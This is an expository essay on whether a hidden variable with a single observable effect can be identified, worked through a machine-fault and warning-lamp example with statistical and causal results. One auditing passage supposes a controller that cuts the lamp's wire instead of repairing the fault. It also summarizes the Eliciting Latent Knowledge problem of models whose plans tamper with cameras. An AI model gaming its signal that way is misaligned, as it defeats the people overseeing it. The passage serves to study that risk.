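# Can a hidden variable with only one observable effect be told apart from its measurement?

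## The question and the terms it needs

A hidden variable, or latent variable, is a quantity that people know only through its effects. Psychologists treat intelligence and self-esteem as hidden variables, and an engineer may treat the wear inside a sealed pump as one. Most hidden variables have several effects, and researchers learn about the variable by comparing those effects. When only one effect is observable, researchers have nothing to compare it with, so it is hard to say what the variable is like. If part of a program responds to that effect, it is also hard to say whether that part represents the variable or only the effect.

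Suppose a machine can develop a fault whose only effect is to light a warning lamp. The fault, Z, is present or absent, and the lamp, X, is on or off. A controller, here a small computer program, gets its input only from the lamp. Its makers trained it to stop the machine when the lamp comes on, and it does so reliably. Inside it, they find a state that comes on with the lamp and causes the shutdown. Does that state mean "fault" or "lamp on"?

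The fault has only one effect, but the lamp may have several causes. Damp wiring can light it without a fault, and a dead bulb can keep it dark despite one. Causation also runs only from the fault to the lamp. Repairing the fault puts the lamp out, but unscrewing the bulb does nothing to the fault. *Formative and Reflective Models*, a short note on measurement theory, uses the word "reflective" for models like this, in which a change to the hidden variable changes the indicator but not the reverse. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, also describes the opposite arrangement, in which the indicators are the causes. For example, hours with friends, family and coworkers make up a person's time in social interaction.

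### What makes the fault a hidden variable

One of the most popular definitions of a latent variable would rule the fault out. On the "local independence" definition, a latent variable is whatever accounts for the association among several observed variables, so that they become independent of one another once it is held fixed. For observed variables X₁ to X_K,

P(X₁, …, X_K | Z) = P(X₁ | Z) × … × P(X_K | Z).

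As Bollen points out, this assumes at least two observed variables. With only one, the equation reduces to P(X | Z) = P(X | Z), which is true for any Z.

Classical test theory, the older theory behind exam and questionnaire scores, defines a "true score" in a way that works with one indicator. A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take the same test over and over, with no influence from earlier rounds. If a faulty machine's lamp would light on nine checks out of ten, the machine's true score is 0.9. That score describes how often the lamp lights on this machine. The fault itself is simply present and is not part of the definition.

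Bollen himself proposes a looser definition, in which a variable is latent in a sample if the sample contains no values of it for at least some cases. The fault meets this definition, and so does the error term in an ordinary regression (the part of an outcome that the predictors leave unexplained), which affects only one outcome. Bollen mentions the error term for readers who find latent variables mystical, since anyone who has run a regression has already used one.

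By this definition, a variable can be hidden in one sample and observed in another. Bollen's example is temperature, which was latent until accurate thermometers let scientists take the reading as the temperature. Similarly, the fault may be hidden from the controller but visible to a mechanic who removes the casing.

*Latent variable theory* (2008) sets three conditions for counting a hidden variable as observed: its link to the data must be deterministic, that link must be causally isolated, and the variable and the data must have the same number of possible values. The lamp can fail all three. A bulb that sometimes dies breaks the first condition, and damp in the wiring breaks the second. The third fails if the fault comes in degrees, because the lamp has only two states. If the lamp met all three conditions, the fault would count as observed. That would not settle the question about the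 controller, because a state that follows a perfect lamp follows the fault equally well.

The *reading* is the observed value that the hidden variable helps to produce, which here is whether the lamp is on or off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes readings from measurement outcomes. The digits on a scale's display are a reading and describe the scale, while "The mass of this object is 20 ± 1 grams" is an outcome and describes the object. Inferring an outcome from a reading requires assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings.

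We can draw a similar distinction for the controller's internal state, calling it a *measurement* if it stands for the reading X and an *abstraction* if it stands for the hidden variable Z, whichever effect reveals Z. (This use of "measurement" is narrower than the encyclopedia's, where the outcome of a measurement concerns the object.) If the fault later began to cause a rattle too, and the controller had a microphone and some way of connecting the rattle with the fault, an abstraction could turn on at the rattle while the lamp stayed dark, but a measurement would turn on only when the lamp did. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another.

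### Three things that people call "one channel"

A *channel* is a route by which information about Z reaches an observer or a system. The controller has one channel, the wire from the lamp. A *second channel* would be any further access to Z, such as a rattle, a mechanic's trusted verdict, a report that the bulb is dead, or the power to cause the fault on purpose and watch what happens. Feedback during training also counts. If the makers had opened the machine after every shutdown and rewarded the controller only for stopping real faults, the controller would have had a second channel while it was learning, even if it now gets only the lamp. In the strict version of the example, the makers reward it by the lamp alone.

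The word "channel" belongs to communications engineering, and some theorists of measurement borrow the mathematics along with the word. An instrument takes the state of an object as its input and delivers a reading as its output, much as a telephone line carries a message. In the notation of the lamp, the information that a reading conveys about the fault is

log [ P(Z | X) / P(Z) ],

so a lit lamp conveys more the further it raises the probability of a fault. The encyclopedia also reports a warning from Luca Mari, who works on the theory of measurement, about how far the comparison goes. A sender's message can be checked as closely as anyone likes without using the line, but nobody has that kind of independent access to the state of an object. With the lamp this is a serious gap. To work out P(Z | X) from data, someone would have to know how often lit lamps go with faults, and the lamp is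 the only sign of a fault that there is.

"One channel" can mean that each case supplies one reading, taken once. This is the *single-channel case* in the strict sense. If an inspector looks once at the lamp on each of a factory's million machines, there is still only one reading per machine, and the only information available is the share of lamps that are lit. Some questionnaires likewise assess a whole trait by asking each respondent a single question. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) deals with such single-item assessments in cross-cultural research.

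It can also mean that someone reads one sensor repeatedly. Suppose the inspector watches a single lamp for an hour while the fault persists. The lamp may flicker, and the pattern of flickering gives information that a glance would miss. The endless retests used to define the "true score" are an imaginary version of this.

"One observable effect" can also mean one signal with many parts. A camera pointed at the machine sends its image down one cable, but the image has thousands of pixels, and the fault may alter many of them in different ways. The camera is then a single channel that carries many observable effects. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory of when hidden sources can be recovered from observed data. It deals mostly with signals of many components, and it treats time series separately from samples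 that have no order in time. The single glance is the limiting case, and an argument about it does not automatically apply to the hour of watching or to the camera.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

The first question is whether the data, together with stated assumptions, determine Z and its relation to X. Statisticians and economists call this identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) gives a test for it. An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if we would know it once we knew the whole population the data come from, rather than just a sample. For the lamp, the unknown quantities are how common the fault is, how often it lights the lamp, and how often the lamp comes on without it.

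In formal terms, a model is a set of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of the unknown parameters θ, and the model is identifiable if

P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

A model is identifiable only if different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that this is a property of the model, not of the estimation method, so a better algorithm can't help when a model lacks it. In their example of a model that lacks it, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then printing "heads" if the number is above zero and "tails" if it isn't. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, and no number of tosses can distinguish them.

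Two hypotheses are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same distribution for everything observed. For example, the hypothesis that the fault is rare and the lamp never misses it can predict the same share of lit lamps as the hypothesis that the fault is common and the lamp often misses it. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* starts from a similar situation, in which two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about everything observable but may have different hidden variables in their models. Equivalence depends on what people can observe, so a mechanic who can check for the fault directly might be able to tell the two lamp hypotheses apart. It also depends on assumptions. Lewbel insists that identification always requires a model, even in a controlled experiment, and that the model includes assumptions about how the data were collected.

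Identifying "the hidden variable" can mean fixing the parameters or fixing the value of Z on a particular machine. An inspector might know exactly how common the fault is and how often the lamp errs, but still be unsure whether the machine in front of him is faulty. Hyvärinen and colleagues admit that it is "not quite clear" how to define identifiability for the latent variables themselves when the data contain noise. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) ask more broadly whether parameters are the only quantities that can be identified.

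The second question is whether a particular system's internal state stands for Z or for X. The word "latent" can be confusing here because it can describe both the fault and something inside the controller. *Latent confusion*, an essay on the word's meanings in AI, distinguishes latent variables from latent states. A latent variable is a hypothesis about the hidden causes of data, while a latent state is a concrete representation inside a trained model, which an experimenter can edit.

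Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Even if the mechanic had opened every machine in the factory and recorded everything about the fault and the lamp, nobody could tell from the records what the controller's state stands for. Conversely, an apprentice who hears that the lamp means a cracked bearing can think about cracked bearings straight away, even if she has no idea how often bearings crack or how far to trust the lamp.

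### Why an auditor cares, and what an auditor can see

For an auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge the controller from outside, the difference between a measurement and an abstraction is practical. The two interpretations predict the same behavior as long as the lamp and the fault occur together. They can predict different behavior if the two stop occurring together and the controller can detect this, or if it can act on one without the other. Suppose its makers upgrade the controller so that it can work on the machine to clear the condition its internal state stands for. It would have to repair the machine if that state stands for the fault, but could just cut the wire if the state stands for the lamp. People who audit AI models trained on narrow data have the same worry about how those models will behave outside their training conditions.

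An indicator lamp can fail to match the condition it is taken to show. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and the plant went on losing coolant for over two hours. The light was not their only evidence, since there were other indications that they did not heed, but the accident shows the danger of treating a reading as the thing it is meant to measure.

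The same accident shows why we have to specify *whose* channels we mean. The reactor's supplier had temporarily installed a special data recorder at the plant during start-up and never removed it. The recorder preserved a large amount of information that helped analysts after the accident. An auditor of the lamp controller may likewise have a second channel that the controller lacks, such as the mechanic's report or the freedom to break a machine deliberately. The auditor can then find out whether there was a fault on a given day when the lamp was lit, even though the controller's only input was the lamp.

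An auditor who can inspect all of the controller's internal states gains a channel to the controller. Whether this is also a channel to the fault depends on what the controller receives.

A system sometimes has information that its users lack. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes an open problem in AI safety that begins with a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Its users search for actions whose predicted results look good on camera. Some of those actions may work by tampering with the cameras, and the model may contain information about the tampering that the picture doesn't reveal. The users have only the picture, so they need a way to get that information out of the model. With the lamp controller, it is unclear whether there is any information to get beyond the lamp itself.

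## Why one reading cannot fix the hidden variable

Suppose the inspector who glances once at each of a million lamps finds 135,000 of them lit, so that P(lamp on) = 0.135. Call the three unknown quantities π, a and b:

π = P(fault), a = P(lamp on | fault), b = P(lamp on | no fault).

Only one equation connects them to what he has seen:

πa + (1 − π)b = 0.135.

Many sets of values satisfy it. Here are three, with the beliefs that follow from each.

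| Story | π | a | b | Share of lamps lit | Chance of a fault if lit | Chance of a fault if dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lamp | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Perfect lamp | 0.135 | 1 | 0 | 0.135 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak lamp | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.135 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

Bayes' theorem gives the last two columns. With the ordinary lamp, for example, 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of machines are faulty and have a lit lamp, and 13.5% of all machines have a lit lamp, so the chance that a machine with a lit lamp is faulty is 0.09 / 0.135, or about 0.67.

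The stories differ most on how many of the 865,000 dark machines are faulty: none if the lamps are perfect, 10,000 if they are ordinary, and 400,000 if they are weak. The inspector ought to run the factory very differently in each case, but his records would be the same, and so would the training data of a controller that learned only from these lamps.

### Any belief about the fault fits the same records

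It is easy to make more stories like these. Pick any two numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance of a fault when the lamp is lit, and r the chance of a fault when it is dark. Then set

π = 0.135p + 0.865r, a = 0.135p / π, b = 0.135(1 − p) / (1 − π),

and the share of lit lamps comes out at 0.135 again. The inspector can therefore combine any belief about the lit machines with any belief about the dark ones, and the lamps will never prove him wrong. He may want to assume that a fault makes the lamp more likely to come on. That rules out the pairs in which p is no greater than r, which is only half of them.

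Checking more machines doesn't help, just as more tosses didn't help with the simulated coin. The probability of any given count of lit lamps depends on π, a and b only through πa + (1 − π)b, which is 0.135 in all three stories. More machines would help if he already knew how often the lamp errs, or could look at the same lamp several times.

Knowing the approximate true values doesn't help either. If the ordinary-lamp story is true, raising the fault rate from 10% to 10.1% and lowering the lamp's hit rate from 0.90 to about 0.892 leaves the share of lit lamps at 0.135. Any region around the true values, however small, contains infinitely many others that fit equally well. Statisticians say such parameters are not even *locally* identifiable.

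*Blessing of Dependence* (Gu, 2022) proves this for larger models with several two-valued hidden variables, each with its own readings. If one hidden variable has only a single reading, its frequency and its effect on that reading are not locally identifiable, even if it is correlated with the other hidden variables. Gu's example has three hidden variables and five yes/no readings, only one of which belongs to the first hidden variable. Gu constructed 150 alternative sets of parameters close to the true ones, and all of them gave exactly the true probabilities for the 32 possible patterns of readings. So even if the fault tends to occur together with a leak that has visible effects of its own, a single lamp cannot determine how often the fault occurs or how it affects the lamp.

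McCormick (2026), in *Position*, uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between the distribution of observations and the mechanism that produced it. His example from the history of medicine is the miasma theory, that bad air causes disease. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict outbreaks, and cleaning them up often improved health, as both the miasma theory and the germ theory predict. McCormick argues that more cases of the same kind would not necessarily have settled which theory was right. The germ theory became compelling when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes. Unlike the inspector with his one lamp, the observers of miasma had many signs, so the number of signs is not all that matters.

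### Deleting the fault from the graph

The lamp example is a special case of a general theorem about causal graphs. In these graphs, an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's direct causes are called its parents, and its direct effects are called its children. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own random error, and the errors are independent of each other. The lamp's graph is just Z → X.

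Evans (2015), in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks*, asks what a graph with hidden variables implies for the observed ones. His Lemma 3.9 concerns a hidden variable u with "no parents and at most one child". If we delete u from the graph, the set of probability distributions that the graph allows for the observed variables does not change. In his notation, where D is the graph, V the set of observed variables and D₋ᵤ the graph without u,

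M(D, V) = M(D₋ᵤ, V).

The first half of the two-part proof shows that any distribution of X that is possible with the hidden variable is also possible without it. The lamp is a function of the fault and the lamp's own error, X = f(Z, E). If we treat the pair (Z, E) as the lamp's error, X is a function of its error alone and has the same distribution as before. For example, a program could simulate the ordinary lamp by drawing one random number to decide whether there is a fault and another to decide whether the lamp comes on. Renaming both draws "lamp noise" would not change the program's output.

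Conversely, anything possible without the hidden variable is also possible with it, because the function for the lamp need not depend on the fault.

The first half depends on the fault having only one child. If the fault also caused a rattle, we could not put it into both the lamp's error and the rattle's error, because the two errors would no longer be independent. A hidden variable with two children can make them correlated, which is how we can detect it.

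Evans makes very few assumptions. The hidden variable can take any set of values, so the fault may be present or absent, come in degrees, or consist of several quantities. The function f and the distribution of the errors can have almost any form. Typical latent variable models assume more, and Evans warns that their assumptions can restrict the distribution of the observed variables. For example, if an engineer knew that a gauge's errors followed a single bell curve, two humps in the readings would be evidence of two hidden states. That inference would depend on what the engineer knew about the errors, and Evans argues that such an assumption may be arbitrary and untested.

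The lemma shows that the graph with a fault and the graph without one allow the same distributions for the lamp. It doesn't show that there is no fault. The two graphs still differ over what would happen if a mechanic repaired the fault, since only one of them includes a fault.

Experimenting on the lamp would not help the inspector, though experiments often reveal what observation alone can't. If patients who take a drug tend to recover, either the drug helps them or some hidden factor makes them more likely both to take it and to recover, and assigning the drug at random can distinguish the two. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024) give this example in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, but they also prove a limit on what experiments on the visible variables can show. Even an experimenter who can record the natural value of every visible variable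 and then force it to any value can learn only which visible variables affect which others, and which groups of them share a hidden cause. A hidden cause of a single variable creates no such group. The inspector can note whether the lamp is lit and then unscrew the bulb or wire it to a battery, but he will learn nothing about the fault this way. He would have to cause or repair the fault itself, which would be a second channel.

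So far the fault has had no causes in the graph. Suppose instead that long running hours cause it and that the inspector has the hours on record, so the graph is hours → fault → lamp. Another of Evans's lemmas lets us draw an arrow from each parent of the hidden variable to each of its children, then erase the arrows into the hidden variable. This leaves an arrow from hours to lamp and a fault with no parents and one child, which we already know we can delete. The records therefore fit a graph with no fault, in which long hours light the lamp directly.

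This second step relies on being free to give the hidden variable as many values as we like. If the fault can only be present or absent, and a gauge with many possible readings replaces the lamp, then the distribution of readings at each number of hours must be a blend of the same two distributions. A direct arrow has no such restriction. The restriction disappears with a lamp that is only on or off, because any chance of its being lit is a blend of "always on" and "always off". *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (2025) relies on the same freedom when it absorbs one hidden variable into another that affects everything the first one affects, because the merged variable needs enough values to encode both.

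### A gauge instead of a lamp

The same thing happens in the linear models that psychologists and economists often use. Let Z be the wear inside a sealed pump, which comes in degrees, and let X be the reading of a gauge, measured from its average. The model is

X = λZ + ε,

where λ, the *loading*, is the amount by which the reading rises for each unit of wear, and ε is noise unrelated to the wear. The variances then satisfy

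Var(X) = λ² Var(Z) + Var(ε).

The inspector can measure the left-hand side, but the right-hand side has three unknowns. Nobody has seen the wear, so we can choose its unit to make Var(Z) equal to 1, which leaves the loading and the noise variance. If the readings have a variance of 25, the loading could be 3 with a noise variance of 16, or 4 with a noise variance of 9. Wear would explain 36% of the variation in the first case and 64% in the second. The loading could also be 0, in which case the gauge does not respond to wear. If wear and noise are both normally distributed, so are the readings, and a normal distribution is fully described by its mean and variance, so nothing else about its shape could help us choose.

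In factor analysis, which fits models like this one to many readings at once, the hidden variables are called factors. *Sparse Bayesian factor analysis when the number of factors is unknown* (2023) calls a factor "spurious" if it loads on only one reading, and moves it into that reading's noise variance. The factor's loading can take any value that leaves some noise variance. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) also builds such a factor into the noise. This is the linear form of Evans's deletion. The word "spurious" could mislead, because it would also apply to real wear that affects only one gauge.

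### What a second lamp adds

Now give every machine a second lamp of the same make. Assume that the two lamps are *conditionally independent*, which means that once we know whether the machine is faulty, seeing one lamp tells us nothing more about the other. Each lamp is still lit on 13.5% of machines, but the inspector can now also count how often both are lit:

P(both on) = πa² + (1 − π)b².

The probability that both lamps are on is 0.083 for the ordinary lamps, 0.135 for the perfect ones and 0.022 for the weak ones. Out of a million machines, about 83,000, 135,000 or 22,000 would have both lamps on, so the inspector can easily tell the three cases apart. If the lamps were independent, both would be on in 0.135², or about 1.8%, of machines, which is only slightly below the 2.2% for weak lamps.

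Even so, two lamps are not enough in general to determine how common the fault is or how reliable the lamps are. Suppose 20% of machines are faulty, a fault lights each lamp with probability 0.645, and a lamp comes on without a fault with probability 0.0075. Each lamp is then lit on 13.5% of machines, and both are lit on 8.325%, exactly as with the ordinary lamps. But the fault is twice as common, and each lamp misses more than a third of the faults. If the lamps are identical, the data give two numbers for three unknowns. If they may differ, there are three numbers (how often each is lit, and how often both are) for five unknowns. Two gauges have the same problem. *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018), an earlier paper under the same title, points out that infinitely many combinations of two loadings and two noise variances imply the same distribution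 for the readings.

The perfect lamps are an exception. If two conditionally independent lamps never disagree, the presence or absence of a fault must completely determine whether each one is lit. Either both light exactly when there is a fault, or both light exactly when there isn't. But the lamps would also never disagree if the manufacturer had wired both bulbs to the same signal. An inspector who assumed that they were conditionally independent would then mistake ordinary lamps for perfect ones.

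Two lamps can also be enough if the fault is correlated with something else. Gu shows that when each hidden variable has two readings, a variable's effect on its readings is identifiable if and only if that variable is correlated with the others. If faults and leaks tend to occur together, signs of a leak give the inspector more evidence about the fault. In practice, the correlation has to be reasonably strong for this to work well. In simulations with two hidden variables and samples of 10,000, Gu found the largest estimation errors when the two were close to independent.

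### Why three lamps usually suffice

K yes/no readings have 2^K possible patterns. The probabilities of these patterns add up to 1, so the data give 2^K − 1 independent numbers. The model has one unknown for how often the fault occurs and two for each lamp.

| Lamps | Free numbers in the data | Unknown parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

At three lamps the numbers match, and we can solve for the parameters directly. Write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the difference that a fault makes to each lamp's chance of being lit, so that d₁ = a₁ − b₁ and so on. The covariance of two lamps, which measures how far they tend to be lit together, is

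c₁₂ = π(1 − π)d₁d₂,

with similar formulas for c₁₃ and c₂₃. The third lamp also supplies a three-way quantity. For each machine, take each lamp's value (1 for on, 0 for off), subtract that lamp's average, and multiply the three results. The average of this product over all machines is

t = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)d₁d₂d₃.

If we square t and divide by the three covariances, the d's cancel:

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = 1 / (π(1 − π)) − 4.

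Everything on the left is observable, so we can find π. We can then get d₁ from c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = π(1 − π)d₁², and d₂ and d₃ in the same way. We can work out each lamp's a and b from how often it is lit. For three ordinary lamps the left-hand side is about 7.11, so π(1 − π) is 0.09 and π is 0.1 or 0.9.

We get two solutions because we can always swap the names of the two hidden states. The second solution is the first with sound machines labelled as faulty, so 90% of machines are in the state we call "fault", and the lamps usually stay dark in that state. Adding more lamps cannot rule out this solution, but we can rule it out by assuming that a fault makes the lamps more likely to come on.

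Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give the general result, using a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. For each reading, make a table with one row for each hidden state, showing the probability of each value of the reading in that state. The *Kruskal rank* of the table is the largest number k such that any k of its rows are linearly independent. With r hidden states, all of which actually occur, and three conditionally independent readings, the parameters are identifiable up to swapping labels if

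k₁ + k₂ + k₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For a fault that is either present or absent, the three ranks must add up to 6. A lamp contributes 2 if the fault changes its chance of being lit and 1 if it doesn't, so all three lamps must respond to the fault. Almost all choices of parameters meet this condition, and Allman and colleagues call such a model *generically* identifiable.

A fault with more grades may need more lamps. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no readings are enough for r hidden states, where the brackets mean rounding up. That gives three lamps for two states and five for three or four, though they don't claim that this is the smallest possible number. They also warn against relying on a simple comparison of the number of parameters with the number of free values in the data. In an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, a model with three hidden states and four yes/no readings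 has 14 parameters, and the data supply 15 free values. The distributions that the model can produce have only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data even though there are fewer parameters than free values.

Three is also the usual number for gauges. If three gauges respond only to the wear, the first gauge's loading λ₁ satisfies λ₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃, where cᵢⱼ is the covariance between gauges i and j. With covariances of 6, 8 and 12, that loading is 2 or −2. Silva and Gramacy (2010), in *Gaussian Process Structural Equation Models with Latent Variables*, state that three such gauges identify the loadings and noise variances up to the scale and sign of the hidden variable, and that two are enough if the noise is not normally distributed. The sign is ambiguous in the same way as the swapped labels, because the covariances don't show whether high values of Z mean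 a lot of wear or very little. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) describes recovering the loadings up to sign as the best one can hope for.

Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, extend the three-reading result to several hidden variables, which can be discrete or continuous. Two of the readings for each hidden variable must vary richly enough with it, while the third only needs a different distribution at each value of the hidden variable. These conditions fix the joint distribution of hidden and observed variables, apart from the labels of the hidden values. To fix the labels, they add an assumption that links each hidden value to something observable. For instance, an engineer might know that one gauge is right on average.

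All these results depend on the readings being conditionally independent, and three lamps give the inspector very little chance to check this. He has seven numbers for seven unknowns, so an exact fit is no evidence that the model is correct. If all three lamps shared a circuit, and power surges lit them while the fault had no effect, the formulas would still return a two-state hidden variable, with its frequency and its effect on each lamp. The inspector would take this variable to be the fault when it was actually the surge.

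## Assumptions and repeated readings that can make one channel enough

The inspector could not work out the fault rate from one look at each lamp, because he had one number and three unknowns. Scientists often do recover hidden distributions from a single instrument, either because they already know something about the instrument or because their readings give more than a single yes or no for each item. Evans's lemma, which lets us delete a hidden variable with only one effect, does not rule this out, because it allows the errors to take almost any form and no longer applies once the variable has a second effect.

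### Knowing the instrument's errors

Suppose the lamp's manufacturer tells the inspector that a fault lights the lamp 90% of the time, and that the lamp comes on in 5% of sound machines. Then only the fault rate is unknown:

π = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10.

The same approach works for the gauge on the sealed pump. Let X = Z + ε, where Z is the wear in the gauge's own units and ε is noise that is independent of the wear. The *characteristic function* of a variable, φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], encodes its whole distribution. When we add independent variables, their characteristic functions multiply, so

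φ_X(t) = φ_Z(t) φ_ε(t), and therefore φ_Z(t) = φ_X(t) / φ_ε(t).

Recovering Z this way is called *deconvolution*. It works wherever φ_ε(t) is not zero, and because characteristic functions are continuous, the values at isolated zeros can be filled in from nearby ones. For example, if the readings and the noise are both normal with mean zero, and their variances are 25 and 16, then φ_X(t) = exp(−12.5t²) and φ_ε(t) = exp(−8t²). The quotient is exp(−4.5t²), so Z is normal with variance 9. In the previous section, the inspector could not tell from the readings whether the noise variance was 16 or 9, but here the inspector already knows it is 16.

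The readings can't confirm that he is right. If he wrongly believes that the noise variance is 9, the division gives a wear variance of 16, and the fit is just as good. But the readings can rule out some false beliefs. With a noise variance of 36, the division would give exp(5.5t²), which can't be a characteristic function because it exceeds 1. Similarly, only 13.5% of all lamps are lit, so a manufacturer would be wrong to claim both that 20% of sound machines have a lit lamp and that a fault makes the lamp more likely to light.

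The error of a standard deconvolution estimate can grow without limit when the assumed noise distribution is wrong, according to a 2004 result by Meister cited in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy, 2020). The paper also describes methods that estimate the noise from a separate sample of pure noise. For the gauge, that would mean readings from pumps whose wear is already known. The manufacturer presumably learned the lamp's error rates in a similar way, by opening machines. Although the inspector has only one channel, he is relying on a second one that someone else used earlier.

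### Finding two groups in one histogram

If nobody knows the size of the gauge's errors, the inspector might assume only their shape. Suppose that sound pumps give readings that follow one normal curve and worn pumps give readings that follow another. The histogram for the whole factory is then a weighted sum of two normal curves, called a *mixture*:

p(x) = πN(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + (1 − π)N(x; μ₀, σ₀²).

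This mixture has five unknowns, but a full histogram provides far more than one number. Teicher (1961), in *Identifiability of Mixtures*, began the study of when such a sum has only one decomposition. Yakowitz (1969) credits him with proving that finite mixtures of normal curves in one dimension are identifiable. They are identifiable because, far enough from the center, the curve with the largest variance accounts for almost all the readings, so the tails determine its mean, variance and weight. We can then subtract it and repeat with the next curve. (If two curves have the same variance, the one with the higher mean dominates on the right.) Yakowitz and Spragins extended the result to normal curves in several dimensions in 1968, according to *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions*.

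Some other shapes don't have this property. A flat distribution from 0 to 2 is also an equal mixture of a flat distribution from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 2, so nobody could tell from the distribution alone whether it contains one group or two. Yakowitz lists mixtures of binomials as not identifiable. The simplest binomial case is a single on-or-off observation, such as one glance at a lamp. Similarly, if one of two biased coins is picked at random and flipped once, the result has the same distribution as a flip of a single coin with a suitable bias.

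The fact that normal mixtures are identifiable is therefore useful only to the extent that the curves are normal. Here are made-up gauge readings from 200 pumps, with the numbers expected under two different accounts.

| Gauge reading | Pumps | Expected from two groups | Expected from one skewed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 33 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
| 15 to 20 | 67 | 68.8 | 66.2 |
| 20 to 25 | 53 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
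| 25 to 30 | 28 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| 30 to 35 | 13 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Above 35 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

In the two-group account, 60% of the pumps are sound, and their readings average 17.8 with a standard deviation of 3.9. The other 40% are worn, and their readings average 25.6 with a standard deviation of 6.6. In the one-group account, the natural logarithm of the reading follows a single normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the median reading is 20. The expected numbers in the two columns always differ by fewer than three pumps. But if the inspector accepts the two-group account, he will conclude that a pump reading 30 has about a 98% chance of belonging to the worn group, which doesn't exist in the one-group account.

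With many thousands of pumps, he could tell these two normal curves apart and test whether their sum fits the histogram. Even if it fits, he can't tell from the histogram whether each curve belongs to a real group, because a single population could have a skewed distribution with exactly the same shape.

Psychologists have met this problem with growth mixture models, which sort people into classes by how they change over time. *Mixture class recovery* describes Bauer and Curran's 2003 finding that a model with several classes could look best even when the population was a single group with non-normal data. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that many applications probably have no real classes to find, and that the fitted classes are divisions of a continuum.

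In *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén replied to Bauer and Curran by discussing new statistical tests and recommending checks against other information. In his example, poor development in mathematics from grades 7 to 10 predicts dropping out of high school. Dropping out is another effect, so this check uses a second channel. It is a reason to take the classes seriously, though a continuum of mathematical progress could also predict dropping out.

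### Watching one lamp over time

Suppose instead that the inspector looks at each machine's lamp many times while the fault remains unchanged, and that the lamp's errors are independent between looks. Each look then works like another lamp of the same make, so three looks are enough for the three-lamp result in the previous section. If he looks hundreds of times, he hardly needs the algebra, because one machine in ten will have its lamp on in about 90% of the looks, and the other machines will have theirs on in about 5%.

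Faults also come and go. In a *hidden Markov model*, a hidden state changes from one time to the next with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and each reading depends only on the state at that moment. Suppose a faulty machine has an 82% chance of being faulty tomorrow, and a sound machine has a 2% chance. The fault rate then stays at 10%. The inspector looks at each lamp on three successive days.

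Once we know whether the machine is faulty on Tuesday, its lamps on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are independent of one another. If it is faulty on Tuesday, the chance that the lamp was on on Monday is

0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05 = 0.747.

If the machine is sound on Tuesday, that chance is 0.067. The two probabilities are the same for Wednesday's lamp, and they are 0.90 and 0.05 for Tuesday's. Tuesday's fault therefore has three conditionally independent readings, although the machine has only one lamp. Monday's reading is not an effect of Tuesday's fault, since it came first, but it carries information about Tuesday because faults persist.

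Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, prove the general result by the same argument. The distribution of three successive readings determines the transition probabilities and the distribution of readings in each state, apart from the names of the states. The proof assumes that the number of states is known, the table of transition probabilities has full rank, and the distributions of readings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. These distributions need not be normal or have any other particular shape. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) notes that there is no equally general result for simple mixtures of independent observations.

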